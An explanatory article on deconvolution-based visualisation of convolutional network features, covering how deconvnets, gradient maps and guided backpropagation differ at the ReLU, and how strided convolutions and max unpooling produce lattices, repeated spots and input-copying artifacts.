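# Artifacts and validity of deconvolution-based visualisation of neural network features

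## How deconvolution turns a unit's activity into an image

Deconvolution-based visualisation is a family of methods for examining convolutional neural networks, programs widely used to recognise what a picture shows. Such a network computes many thousands of intermediate numbers from a picture's pixels and uses them to produce a score for each class ("dog", "keyboard"). Training determines what those numbers stand for; nobody decides it in advance. The methods take one of the numbers and run the network's operations in reverse, layer by layer, back to the pixels. People interpret the resulting image as showing what the number responds to.

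The approach goes back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), whose images seemed to show a network responding to edges in its early layers and to dog faces and birds' legs in later ones. Later researchers have mostly compared it with variants from Simonyan and colleagues (2013) and Springenberg and colleagues (2014). Images made with these methods often also contain regular lattices, repeated spots, and outlines that look copied from the input photograph. Some of these patterns come from the arithmetic of the backward pass and have little to do with what the network learned. Distinguishing them from learned features requires some knowledge of that arithmetic, most of which is simple enough to do by hand.

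### The layers of a convolutional network

A colour photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The first operation is convolution, which uses a small grid of weights called a filter. The network places the filter over one patch of the input, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and adds up the products. It then moves the filter along and repeats the calculation. The sums, arranged by position, form a feature map, and each entry in the map is a unit.

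The stride is the number of pixels the filter moves between successive positions. In their beginner's guide to these operations, Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, give the width of the output as

o = ⌊(i + 2p − k) / s⌋ + 1,

where i is the width of the input, k that of the filter, s the stride and p the width of any border of zeros (the padding) around the input; the half-brackets mean rounding down. A filter 3 wide on an unpadded input 5 wide gives 3 outputs at stride 1 and 2 outputs at stride 2. A stride of 2 has the same effect as computing every position and throwing away every other result.

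Next, the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces each negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged: ReLU(x) = max(x, 0). Some layers then apply max pooling, in which a window slides over the feature map and keeps only the largest value it covers. In an example from the *MaxUnpool2d* documentation of PyTorch, a neural network library, a 4 by 4 grid holds the numbers 1 to 16, row by row, and a 2 by 2 window with stride 2 reduces it to 6, 8, 14 and 16. The position of each maximum is called a pooling switch. Classification doesn't use the switches after pooling, but the backward pass does.

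The network of Zeiler and Fergus stacks five such layers. The first moves 96 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, at stride 2 over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The fifth produces 256 maps of 6 by 6 units, or 9,216 numbers. The last layers combine all their inputs in weighted sums, without sliding filters, and turn these numbers into probabilities for 1,000 classes. Training on 1.3 million labelled photographs adjusts every weight a little at a time to make the probabilities fit the labels.

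### The deconvnet, step by step

Zeiler and two colleagues proposed deconvolutional networks (deconvnets) in 2011 as a way of learning features without labels. The 2013 work uses a deconvnet only to probe an already trained network, whose weights it reuses without further training.

The procedure begins with an ordinary forward pass, in which the network computes all its feature maps for a photograph and the software records every pooling switch. The user then chooses a unit, keeps its value, and sets every other unit in that layer to zero. The deconvnet then works downwards from that layer.

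It first unpools, returning each value in the small map to the position its switch recorded in the larger one and filling every other position with zero. In the grid above, 6, 8, 14 and 16 return to their old places and the other twelve entries are zero, which is why PyTorch describes the operation as only a partial inverse. If the chosen unit holds 14, the unpooled map has a 14 in the bottom row and fifteen zeros.

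The deconvnet then applies the backward ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Zeiler and Fergus justify this step by arguing that feature maps contain no negative values after the forward ReLU, so their reconstructions should contain none either.

Finally, the deconvnet filters with a transposed convolution, which spreads each value of a map over a window of a larger map. This reconstructs the layer below, and the deconvnet repeats the three operations layer by layer until it reaches the pixels.

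Deconvolution is named after its transposed convolution step, but the name is misleading because this step does not invert a convolution. For example, applying the filter (1, 2, 1) with stride 2 to the row (1, 0, 2, 0, 1) gives 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 at the first position and 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 at the second. Transposed convolution multiplies the filter by each value in (3, 3), places one copy of (3, 6, 3) over the first three positions and another over the last three, and adds them where they overlap. The result, (3, 6, 6, 6, 3), has the same length as the original row but different values. No procedure could recover the original row from (3, 3) alone, because the row (0, 1, 1, 1, 0) also produces (3, 3).

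Transposed convolution does not generally undo convolution. Dumoulin and Visin write convolution as multiplication by a matrix C. For a 3 by 3 filter on a 4 by 4 image, C has four rows and sixteen columns, so it turns sixteen pixel values into four outputs. Transposed convolution multiplies those four outputs by Cᵀ, which is C with its rows and columns exchanged, to produce sixteen values. To recover every image, CᵀC would have to be the identity matrix. This is impossible because C has only four rows, so CᵀC has rank at most four, while the identity on sixteen pixels has rank sixteen. Transposed convolution therefore restores the input's shape but not, in general, its values, and each weight connects the same pair of positions as in the original convolution.

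The deconvnet is often described as using flipped filters. This is the same operation, described in terms of how each pixel of the larger map is computed. A window slides over the smaller map, and its weights must be the filter's weights flipped vertically and horizontally.

Dumoulin and Visin advise against the word "deconvolution" because in mathematics it means the true inverse. PyTorch's documentation for *ConvTranspose2d* gives a similar warning and adds that the operation amounts to the gradient of a convolution with respect to its input. The 2013 version of Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, which introduced the visualisation method, says the flipped filters are used to invert the convolution, while the 2014 version says they are used to "approximately invert" it.

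For each feature map, Zeiler and Fergus searched a large set of photographs for the nine that activated it most strongly and projected each of those activations down to pixels separately. They describe the result as resembling a small piece of the photograph, with its structures weighted by how much they contributed to the activation. They note as a limitation that the method shows one activation at a time, not the joint activity of a layer. The resemblance to the photograph also deserves some caution, because the switches come from that photograph and part of its layout therefore enters the image through the unpooling step, before the filters have added anything.

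### Three rules for passing back through a ReLU

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a different question: how much would the score for a class change if each pixel changed slightly? The answer is the gradient of the class score S with respect to the image I, taken at the photograph I₀:

w = ∂S/∂I at I₀, so that near I₀, S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b,

with b a constant. The gradient has one entry for each colour of each pixel. To make a picture of it, Simonyan and colleagues take the largest magnitude among a pixel's three entries, and the result is a gradient map, or saliency map. Computing it takes a single run of backpropagation, the layer-by-layer use of the chain rule that training also relies on.

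They then compared the gradient's backward pass with the deconvnet's and found the two almost identical. At a convolution, both apply the flipped filter. At a max-pooling layer, the gradient goes entirely to the largest entry, since a slight change in any other entry would not have affected the output, and the deconvnet's switches route the signal in the same way. The two passes differ only at the ReLU. If X is the number that entered the ReLU on the forward pass and R is the value arriving from above on the backward pass, the gradient passes R on wherever X was positive, while the deconvnet passes R on wherever R itself is positive, regardless of X. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues added a year later, requires both to be positive.

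Four numbers are enough to cover every combination of signs:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input X | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Backward value R | 4 | 5 | −6 | −7 |
| Gradient passes | 4 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Deconvnet passes | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation passes | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second column, the forward input was −1, so the ReLU output zero. Raising the input to −0.9 would still give zero and change nothing in the layers above. The correct sensitivity is therefore zero, but the deconvnet passes on a 5. In the third column, raising the input by 0.1 would lower the chosen unit's activity by about 0.6. The correct sensitivity is therefore about −6, but both the deconvnet and guided backpropagation replace it with zero. After one such change, the values below it are no longer derivatives of the unit's activity, and further changes at each lower ReLU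 compound the error.

Only the gradient map therefore has an immediate interpretation. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) reach the same conclusion in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, which builds all three methods as variants of one reversed network. The methods also differ in one small way beyond the ReLU. The network of Zeiler and Fergus includes contrast normalisation, which rescales responses across feature maps, and their deconvnet leaves it out on the way back. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this omission on the 2012 image classifier AlexNet and found that it mattered little.

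The ReLU rule used in deconvolution has no clear meaning, and it is preferred largely because of how the images look. In a footnote to the 2014 version, Zeiler and Fergus report that they also tried the forward mask, which the gradient uses, and that the visualisations were much less clear. The clarity of an image is not evidence that it represents the network accurately. The rule is still available in Captum, a library of explanation methods for PyTorch, whose *Deconvolution* method uses it in place of the true gradient at each ReLU. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey methods that divide a prediction among the features of an input. They argue that all of these methods make assumptions and that a heatmap should come with a statement of those behind it. For deconvolution images, that statement should include the ReLU rule.

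Guided backpropagation was developed because the deconvnet worked poorly on a network without pooling. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) found that a convolution with stride 2 could replace max pooling without loss of accuracy on several benchmarks, and they trained a network with no pooling layers. Such a network has no switches, so the deconvnet needs no photograph and ought to show directly the pattern a unit responds to. It did so for the first three layers, but in higher layers it gave no sharp or recognisable structure.

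Springenberg and colleagues explain that a unit in a low layer responds to something close to a single pattern, which the backward pass can rebuild, while a unit in a high layer responds to many different arrangements, so there is no single image to recover. The backward pass then has to get its detail from a particular photograph. The gradient gets this detail even without pooling, because it uses a record of which forward inputs were positive, and that record differs between photographs. They added this record to the deconvnet's own rule, and suggest that it replaces the missing switches.

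"Striving for Simplicity" compared the methods on equal terms by replacing the strides with 2 by 2 max pooling after training, so that each method could be run with or without switches. Guided backpropagation worked equally well either way, but the deconvnet failed completely without switches. Because adding pooling so late might have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, the paper also visualised a second network that had pooling from the start, and guided backpropagation again gave the cleaner images. The images were compared by eye, on a few example photographs, and only for how clean they looked. The comparison does show that sharp images of high-layer units depend on information from the photograph, but it doesn't show how much the unit itself contributes. Later experiments found that deconvnet images hardly depend on which unit the user chose.

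*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) classes all three rules as deconvolutional methods. It distinguishes them from methods that alter the input and measure the effect, and from methods that construct a new input. Activation maximisation constructs a new input by changing an image step by step so that it excites a chosen unit more strongly. Simonyan and colleagues, who credit the idea to a 2009 report by Erhan and colleagues, began with a blank image and maximised S(I) − λ‖I‖², where the second term penalises large pixel values.

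### Artifacts, architecture effects and learned features

A pattern in one of these images can have three different origins.

A method artifact is a part of the visualisation that comes from the backward procedure and corresponds to nothing the network computes. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) prove in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that in a small network with random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input photograph, whichever class score it starts from. If the input is a photograph of a cat, the visualisation will show the cat's outline, although the network has learned nothing about cats. The backward ReLU, acting together with small filters, produces the outline.

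An architecture effect reflects how the network really treats pixels, but it comes from the network's strides, pooling or padding and not from training. Mahendran and Vedaldi give the example of the size of the region that a visualisation fills. The image for a unit in the last pooling layer seems confined to part of the frame. The filters and pooling windows do restrict the unit to a region of pixels, but this region is much larger than the part that shows. When Mahendran and Vedaldi rescaled the intensities, the sides of the region also appeared faintly. A test with random filter weights confirmed that the extent of the response comes from the architecture. The network did not learn the visible boundary, and pixels some way beyond it can still affect the unit.

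A learned feature is a pattern the network responds to because of its trained weights. Zeiler and Fergus describe a feature map in the fifth layer for which the nine photographs that activate it most strongly appear to have little in common. The deconvnet images highlight the grass in the background. If that reading is correct, training produced a grass detector, and the visualisation revealed this when it was not obvious from the photographs alone.

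The picture alone is seldom enough to tell which of these a pattern is. A fine grid, for instance, could come from the backward pass alone or reflect real unevenness in how much the network uses neighbouring pixels.

A visualisation offered as evidence of a learned feature should therefore, at a minimum, change when the trained weights change. The usual check is to replace some of the weights with random numbers and make the image again. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies this check to the last three feed-forward layers of VGG16, a standard image classifier, on the reasoning that a method sensitive to what the network learned should then give a clearly different map. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten randomly chosen layers and scores the change as one minus the absolute correlation between the original and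 new maps, so 0 means the maps are perfectly correlated and 1 means they are uncorrelated.

It is easy to read too much into either result of the randomisation check. An image made by scrambling the weights into coloured noise would change whenever any weight changed, yet it would reveal nothing. A pattern that survives randomisation may come from the architecture rather than the visualisation method. Its survival shows only that it does not depend on the weights the experimenter replaced.

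An image that characterises one unit should also change meaningfully when the backward pass starts from a different unit and the photograph stays the same. Mahendran and Vedaldi state the requirement in nearly these terms. It is harder to meet than it sounds, because the switches and the ReLU record are the same whichever unit the user selects.

Finally, the image should predict how the unit's activity changes when someone alters the input or the network. If a visualisation attributes the activity to grass, painting over the grass should reduce the activity, and painting over a dog in the foreground should leave it much the same. A gradient map predicts the effect of slight changes by construction, because the sum of each pixel's change multiplied by its signed entry in w approximates the change in the score. This approximation may fail for a change as large as painting over a lawn. The values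 in a deconvnet image are not rates of change of the unit's activity, so they don't provide such predictions even for slight changes. Any claim based on them needs a separate experiment, such as the one in which Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of a photograph with a grey square and found that the activity fell.

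## How strided convolutions produce lattices

When a transposed convolution has a stride greater than 1, its overlapping filter copies can cover some pixels more times than their neighbours. These differences repeat at a fixed spacing across the whole image, which makes them the simplest source of lattices in deconvolution images. Researchers usually call the finest lattice, which repeats every two pixels, a checkerboard.

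### Counting the overlaps

Number the weights along a filter of width k from 0 to k − 1, and call each one a tap. With stride s, the value at position i of the smaller map, multiplied by tap j, goes to pixel si + j of the larger map. Pixel x therefore receives one contribution for each tap whose number leaves the same remainder as x on division by s. If r is that remainder, the number of contributions is

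n(r) = ⌈(k − r) / s⌉,

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. Pixels near the edge of the image receive fewer, and padding shifts the pattern sideways, but neither changes the spacing.

With a filter 3 wide and stride 2, even-numbered pixels receive two contributions, from taps 0 and 2, while odd-numbered pixels receive only one, from tap 1. In two dimensions the horizontal and vertical counts multiply, so the four pixels of each 2 by 2 block receive 4, 2, 2 and 1 contributions. If every weight and every incoming value is 1, these counts are also the pixel values, and one pixel in four is four times as bright as its diagonal neighbour. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, call this uneven overlap. It occurs whenever the filter width is not a multiple of the stride.

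| Filter width | Stride | Counts in one dimension | Highest and lowest counts in two dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2, 1 | 4 and 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 4, 3 | 16 and 9 |
| 11 | 4 | 3, 3, 3, 2 | 9 and 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1, 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1, 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 16 | 16 | 1 throughout | 1 and 1 |

Wider filters reduce the contrast, because one extra contribution matters less when every pixel already has several. AlexNet's first layer has filters 11 pixels wide with stride 4. Out of every sixteen pixels, nine receive 9 contributions, six receive 6 and one receives 4, so the lattice consists of dark dots four pixels apart. Zeiler and Fergus changed the filters to 7 pixels wide with stride 2, which lowers the ratio between the largest and smallest counts from 2.25 to about 1.8 and reduces the spacing to two pixels.

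The count is also the number of filter positions that cover the pixel when the network processes a photograph. A lattice in a gradient map can therefore be an architecture effect that reflects a real difference in how much the network uses neighbouring pixels. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation apply the same transposed convolutions and can produce the same lattice, but because of the backward ReLU, the lattice's contrast in their images doesn't measure the difference in sensitivity.

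### Why even overlap is not enough

Counting contributions treats all the weights as equal, and in a trained filter they are not. Suppose the smaller map holds the same value c everywhere. A pixel with remainder r then receives c times W(r), the sum of all the taps whose numbers leave remainder r. The result is flat only if

W(0) = W(1) = … = W(s − 1).

At stride 2, this means that the even-numbered taps must have the same sum as the odd-numbered ones.

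The filter (1, 2, 1) meets this condition, since 1 + 1 = 2. Applied to the row (3, 3) with stride 2, it gives (3, 6, 6, 6, 3), which is flat except at the ends, even though the middle pixel receives two contributions and its neighbours one each. The filter (1, 1, 1) has the same overlaps but gives (3, 3, 6, 3, 3). On a longer row of 3s, the output would keep alternating between 3 and 6.

A filter can also fail the condition when the overlap is even. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) give the example of a 2 by 2 filter with 1 and 1 in its top row and 1 and −1 in its bottom row, moved at stride 2. Every pixel receives exactly one contribution, but the bottom-right pixel of each block receives the −1, so the gradient of the summed outputs is a regular grid of −1s among 1s. If a backward ReLU followed, it would replace each −1 with 0, leaving a grid with the same spacing but less contrast.

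Engineers knew the equal-sum condition from signal processing before anyone applied it to neural networks. Sugawara, Shiota and Kiya, in *Convolutional Neural Networks without Any Checkerboard Artifacts*, start from earlier work on linear interpolators, systems that insert zeros between the values of a signal and then filter it. In that field, the taps that share a remainder form a polyphase filter, and their sum is its DC value. An interpolator avoids the lattice if and only if all its polyphase filters have the same DC value. Sugawara and colleagues also give the condition as a factorisation. If H(z) describes the filter, with each power of z⁻¹ standing for a shift of one pixel, then

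H(z) = P(z)H₀(z), where H₀(z) = 1 + z⁻¹ + … + z⁻⁽ˢ⁻¹⁾,

and P(z) is any other filter. The two forms are equivalent because H₀ is zero at every s-th root of unity except 1, and H is zero at all those points exactly when the sums W(r) are equal.

The factor H₀ copies each value into s neighbouring pixels, as image software does when it enlarges a picture by the nearest-neighbour method. A filter therefore avoids the lattice exactly when it has the same effect as nearest-neighbour enlargement followed by an ordinary convolution. The filter (1, 2, 1) avoids the lattice because it is (1, 1) convolved with (1, 1).

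In two dimensions the two forms are no longer equivalent. *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (Kinoshita and Kiya, 2020) requires the filter to contain an s by s block of ones as a factor. This guarantees equal sums, but it is stricter than necessary for a constant signal. For a 4 by 4 filter at stride 2, equal sums impose three equations on the sixteen weights, while factoring imposes seven.

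Real layers combine many feature maps. If map m arrives with the constant value A(m), each pixel receives the total over all maps of A(m) times that map's W(r). Differences in W(r) between remainders might cancel across maps for one set of arriving values and not for another, so Sugawara and colleagues require W(r) to be the same for every remainder within each map. If a layer gives each remainder its own bias, a learned constant added to the output, they require those biases to be equal too. The bias condition doesn't affect visualisation of a classifier, because the backward pass through a convolution adds no biases.

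The condition applies only to constant signals, and the backward pass for a single unit starts from a signal that is far from constant. Its first transposed convolution places a single copy of each filter, so no copies overlap. A lattice can develop in lower layers, where many copies have merged and neighbouring values are similar. The backward ReLU should make this more likely, because a map without negative values has a positive average unless it is entirely zero, whereas positive and negative values in a true gradient can cancel.

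Training rarely produces filters that meet the condition exactly. Kinoshita and Kiya attribute this to the difficulty of satisfying an exact equality by optimisation. Odena and colleagues found that even image generators whose filter width is a multiple of the stride often learn filters that produce lattices, though milder ones. Classifier training favours the condition even less, since it rewards correct labels and not a smooth backward pass.

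### Skipped pixels and stacked strides

The most extreme case in the table is a filter one pixel wide with stride 2. It uses one pixel in each 2 by 2 block and skips the other three. When the signal is projected back to the input, the skipped pixels receive nothing, so only a weight of zero would satisfy the equal-sum condition.

This filter appears in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) explains that the blocks that halve the width of the network's feature maps split into two branches, both of which begin with such a filter. Three-quarters of the positions in the incoming map therefore have no influence on the block's output, so the zeros at those positions in that layer's gradient map are correct.

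One revision moves the first branch's stride to a later 3 by 3 filter. This raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, from 76.21% to 76.66%, which suggests that the skipped positions held some useful information. It does not remove the lattice, because a 3 by 3 filter at stride 2 still gives the pixels in each 2 by 2 block counts of 4, 2, 2 and 1. A further revision, which added about 0.3 percentage points, changes the second branch to average each 2 by 2 block before applying an unstrided filter. Averaging gives all four pixels the same weight, so this step satisfies the equal-sum condition in the backward pass.

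When strided layers follow one another, their strides multiply. Suppose a constant row of 1s passes back through two layers, each with the filter (1, 1, 1) and stride 2. The first layer turns it into 2, 1, 2, 1. In the second layer's output, each even-numbered pixel is the sum of two neighbouring values, which is always 3, and each odd-numbered pixel is a single value, either 2 or 1. The result is 3, 2, 3, 1, 3, 2, 3, 1, which repeats every four pixels instead of every two. In two dimensions, the brightest pixels are nine times as bright as the darkest.

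In general, a layer produces a lattice whose spacing in pixels is the layer's stride multiplied by the strides of all the layers between it and the image. ResNet-50 halves the width of its feature maps five times, once by max pooling and four times by strided convolution. The convolutions can therefore produce lattices with spacings of 2, 8, 16 and 32 pixels in the same image. Measuring the spacing is a quick way to identify the likely source layer, although different combinations of strides can have the same product.

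### The patch embedding of a vision transformer

Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers before relating the patches to one another. This first step, called patch embedding, is a strided convolution whose filter width equals its stride, commonly 16 pixels.

Each pixel belongs to exactly one patch, so the embedding cannot produce uneven overlap, but it can still produce a pattern that repeats every 16 pixels. Each of the 256 positions in a patch has its own weight. The equal-sum condition would require all 256 weights to be equal, and such a filter could measure only the average brightness of a patch. With any other filter, patches that receive similar values from the layer above will show similar textures when those values are projected back to pixels. No filter crosses a patch boundary, so the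 image can also change abruptly there.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) compared two ResNets with a transformer that uses 16-pixel patches. The paper used gradients to map which pixels of a training photograph influenced the prediction for a test photograph, and averaged each map over 20 noisy copies. The transformer's maps consistently showed visible patches, and often looked uniform within each patch. The paper attributes the visible patches to the patch embedding, through which the gradient passes separately for each patch. This explains the boundaries between patches but not the uniformity within them, because neighbouring pixels have different weights and can receive different gradients. The learned filters or the averaging may account for the uniformity.

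A grid in a transformer's heatmap can come from enlarging a coarse map rather than from a strided filter. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) examined class activation maps, which are made by computing relevance on a network's last feature map and enlarging the result to the size of the photograph. In three transformers, that feature map is 7 by 7 and the result is enlarged 32 times, so the edges of the visible blocks coincide with the edges of the 49 cells. Gradient maps of the same networks, computed at full resolution, had no such blocks. For Swin, one of the three, the gradient maps showed a finer texture aligned with the windows within which that network relates patches, though the paper bases this only on visual inspection.

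### Lattices in generated images

Much of the experimental evidence on lattices comes from networks that generate images, where the transposed convolution is part of the forward pass and the lattice appears as a flaw in the output image. The same arithmetic produces lattices in the backward pass of a visualisation, where someone may mistake them for learned features.

Odena and colleagues worked mainly with generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to make pictures that a second network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish from real ones. They built three generators. The first used transposed convolutions in its last two layers, and its pictures contained lattices with spacings of 2 and 4 pixels. The second used a transposed convolution only in its last layer, and its pictures contained only the 2-pixel lattice. The third used resize-convolution throughout, enlarging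 each map by the nearest-neighbour method before applying an ordinary convolution, and its pictures had no lattice. The equal-sum condition predicts this result, because nearest-neighbour enlargement supplies the factor H₀.

Pictures from the same three designs showed the same differences before any training, when the weights were still random, so a lattice can appear without training. Switching to resize-convolution also removed the lattices produced by networks that redraw a photograph in an artistic style. The evidence is a set of example pictures, with no measurement of lattice strength, but the effect is large enough to see and agrees with the overlap calculation.

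The calculation also helps explain why lattices stand out in strongly coloured areas. A generator can produce an average colour largely from its biases, which are the same at every pixel. Colours further from the average depend more on the transposed convolutions, and the lattice's amplitude grows in proportion to the signal passing through them.

Music generators offer a better test of how much a lattice depends on training, because in sound it appears as sharp peaks at particular frequencies. *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025) derives their positions. A transposed convolution is equivalent to inserting s − 1 zeros between neighbouring values and then applying an ordinary convolution. Inserting the zeros repeats the signal's frequency spectrum, so the strong component at frequency zero (the signal's average) reappears at regular intervals. A short filter can weaken these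 copies but is unlikely to cancel them all, although a filter of s equal weights would. Each further layer copies the peaks from earlier layers. EnCodec, a neural audio compressor with strides of 8, 5, 4 and 2, multiplies the length of the signal by 320 and should produce 161 peaks.

The paper tests the role of training by comparing four versions of DAC, another audio compressor. Two were trained on the same music collection from different random starting weights, and one was trained on each of two other collections. The peaks appeared at the same frequencies in all four versions, with slightly different heights. The strides fix the spacing of the pattern, and the learned weights affect its strength. Training can also influence whether a lattice appears at all, since a filter with equal sums would remove it.

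Music generators still leave such peaks. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026) use them in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* to recognise tracks from Suno v5, a commercial generator. *MUSEBENCH* (2026) reports periodic ripples in the output spectrum even when the input is flat, as expected for filters that fail the equal-sum condition.

### Lattices in backward passes

In their experiment most relevant to visualisation, Odena and colleagues changed the discriminator instead of the generator. A generator learns from gradients that pass backwards through the discriminator, so a lattice in those gradients could influence the pictures it learns to make. They used a generator whose design neither favoured nor discouraged lattices. The generated pictures showed a strong lattice with two-pixel spacing when the discriminator's first layer had a stride of 2, but only a very mild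 one when that layer had a stride of 1.

The lattice in the generated pictures came from a backward pass through a strided classifier, the same operation that produces a gradient map. Such a network is much more sensitive to some input pixels than to others, in the article's words "for no good reason". Lattices also appear in the article's examples from DeepDream, a program that alters pictures to activate a network's units.

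Kinoshita and Kiya examined the gradients themselves by sending a constant signal backwards through the second layer of a small classifier with 3 by 3 filters and stride 2. This tests the equal-sum condition directly, and the result contained a lattice. The lattice disappeared when they added a fixed layer before the strided one to sum each 2 by 2 block with equal weights.

Sugawara and colleagues had earlier done much the same with ResNet-32, a small classifier. They added the factor H₀ either as a separate layer before each strided convolution or as part of each filter, and both methods removed the lattice from the gradient in the first strided layer. They repeated the experiment with the deeper ResNet-110 in *Checkerboard artifacts free convolutional neural networks* (2019). Both methods again removed the lattice, but on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, the separate layer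 raised the classification error from 12.75% to 16.44%, while building the factor into the filters lowered it to 11.21%. Removing the lattice therefore cannot by itself explain the improvement.

Lattices can also appear in the backward pass of an untrained network. In *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time*, Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) tried to reconstruct photographs from a network's hidden-layer activity by changing an image step by step until it produced the same activity. They compared an ordinary ResNet34 with a version that shrinks its maps by smooth interpolation, both with random weights. They traced the noise in the ordinary network's reconstructions to its strided convolutions, particularly the 1 by 1 filters that pass a signal back to only one position in four.

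Noise of this kind can also inflate a reconstruction's score when the network used to evaluate it has similar strides. Herdt and colleagues reconstructed animal photographs from an early stage of ResNet50, then used cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, to compare a second network's activity for each reconstruction with its activity for the original photograph. When the second network was ResNet34, plain step-by-step optimisation scored 0.974 and a method based on an image generator scored 0.954. With VGG19, which shrinks its maps by max pooling, the generator method scored higher, at 0.801 against 0.722 for optimisation. The two ResNets have more in common than their strides, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the lattice, but a reconstruction that fits the pixels one ResNet uses most has an advantage when it is evaluated with another that uses the same pixels.

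## How max pooling produces repeated spots and copies the input

Max pooling shrinks a feature map, as a strided convolution does. Its backward step, unpooling, puts each value at one position in a window and leaves the rest at zero, rather than spreading the value over the window as a transposed convolution does. The filters in the next step can turn these isolated values into repeated spots. Unpooling also takes the positions from the photograph, so it can copy the photograph's outlines into an image that is supposed to describe a unit.

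### From isolated values to repeated spots

In the following example, a 2 by 2 pooling window moves at stride 2 over a 4 by 4 feature map. In the backward pass, the upper two windows receive the values 2 and 1, and the lower two receive 1 and 3.

| Row | Feature map on the forward pass | Map after unpooling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 5, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| 3 | 4, 0, 0, 2 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
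| 4 | 0, 1, 6, 0 | 0, 0, 3, 0 |

The forward values determine only where each arriving value goes. In the upper-left window, the largest forward value is the 5 in the first row, so the arriving 2 goes there.

None of the four surviving values is negative, so the backward ReLU changes nothing. The transposed convolution then places a copy of the filter at each of the four positions, multiplied by 2, 1, 1 and 3. If the filter looks like a short diagonal stroke, the layer below will contain four diagonal strokes of varying strength.

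In a row of pooling windows 2 wide, neighbouring switches are one, two or three positions apart, so copies of a filter 3 wide often overlap. The copies still look separate if most of the filter's weight is near its centre. A real layer adds up copies from many feature maps, each with its own filter and switches. Spots from a high layer also pass through the pooling layers below, whose switches vary from place to place and distort each copy differently. Near-identical spots are therefore most likely if they start at the lowest pooling layer, or if the switches below them repeat regularly.

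Zeiler and Fergus pool over overlapping 3 by 3 windows at stride 2, so up to four windows can share one maximum. The true gradient adds the values from all of these windows. According to PyTorch's documentation, its unpooling function may be nondeterministic when switches coincide, so the brightness of such a spot can depend on the software.

### Unpooling to a fixed position

Without recorded switches, unpooling has to use a fixed position in each window. A Georgia Tech lecture slide calls one version of this a "bed of nails". It enlarges a 2 by 2 map holding 1, 2, 3 and 4 by putting each number in the upper-left corner of its own 2 by 2 block, with zeros elsewhere. The numbers are then evenly spaced, and the next filter turns them into a regular grid of spots.

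Unpooling to a fixed position and then applying a stride-1 filter is equivalent to a transposed convolution whose stride equals the pooling stride. As with strided convolutions, the lattice therefore disappears only if the filter meets the equal-sum condition.

Recorded switches break up this grid. If each of the four positions in a window were equally likely to hold the maximum, regardless of the value arriving from the layer above, each would receive a quarter of that value on average, and the average over many photographs would be flat. A single image would still contain isolated values, but they would be scattered irregularly.

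Mahendran and Vedaldi compared unpooling with recorded switches to unpooling to the centre of each window, using a photograph of a trilobite and four ReLU rules. The recorded switches made the images only slightly clearer. With guided backpropagation's ReLU rule, centred unpooling still gave a recognisable trilobite, which they judged arguably crisper than the ordinary deconvnet image. They conclude that sharpness depends most on the backward ReLU, then on the record of which forward inputs were positive, and least on the switches.

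This is compatible with Springenberg and colleagues' finding that the deconvnet failed without switches, since the deconvnet does not use the ReLU record. Mahendran and Vedaldi also judged the images by eye.

### When a whole window is zero

Even recorded switches can form a regular grid. After the forward ReLU, some pooling windows contain only zeros. All positions in such a window tie for the maximum, so the switch depends on how the software breaks ties.

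According to its documentation, PyTorch's general-purpose *torch.argmax* function returns the index of the first of several equal maxima. An older version of PyTorch's pooling code, kept in the Android source repository, also selects the first maximum. It scans each window row by row from the upper left and replaces the current maximum only with a strictly larger value. Boustany (2024), in *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff*, also reports that automatic differentiation libraries use the first index.

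An all-zero window therefore has its switch in the upper-left corner. Suppose the ReLU's inputs were −3 and −1 in the top row and −4 and −2 in the bottom row, and a 5 arrives from the layer above. Unpooling puts the 5 in the upper-left corner. The true gradient and guided backpropagation then apply the forward ReLU mask, which removes the 5 because −3 is not positive. The deconvnet has no such mask, so the 5 remains.

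Across a region of all-zero windows, the surviving values are one pooling stride apart. If each window in a row receives a 1, unpooling gives 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. Away from the ends, the filter (−1, 3, −1) turns this into 3, −2, 3, −2, and the next backward ReLU leaves 3, 0, 3, 0. In two dimensions, the same process can fill a flat region with evenly spaced spots. On the same unpooled row, the filter (1, 2, 1), which meets the equal-sum condition, would instead give a constant 2.

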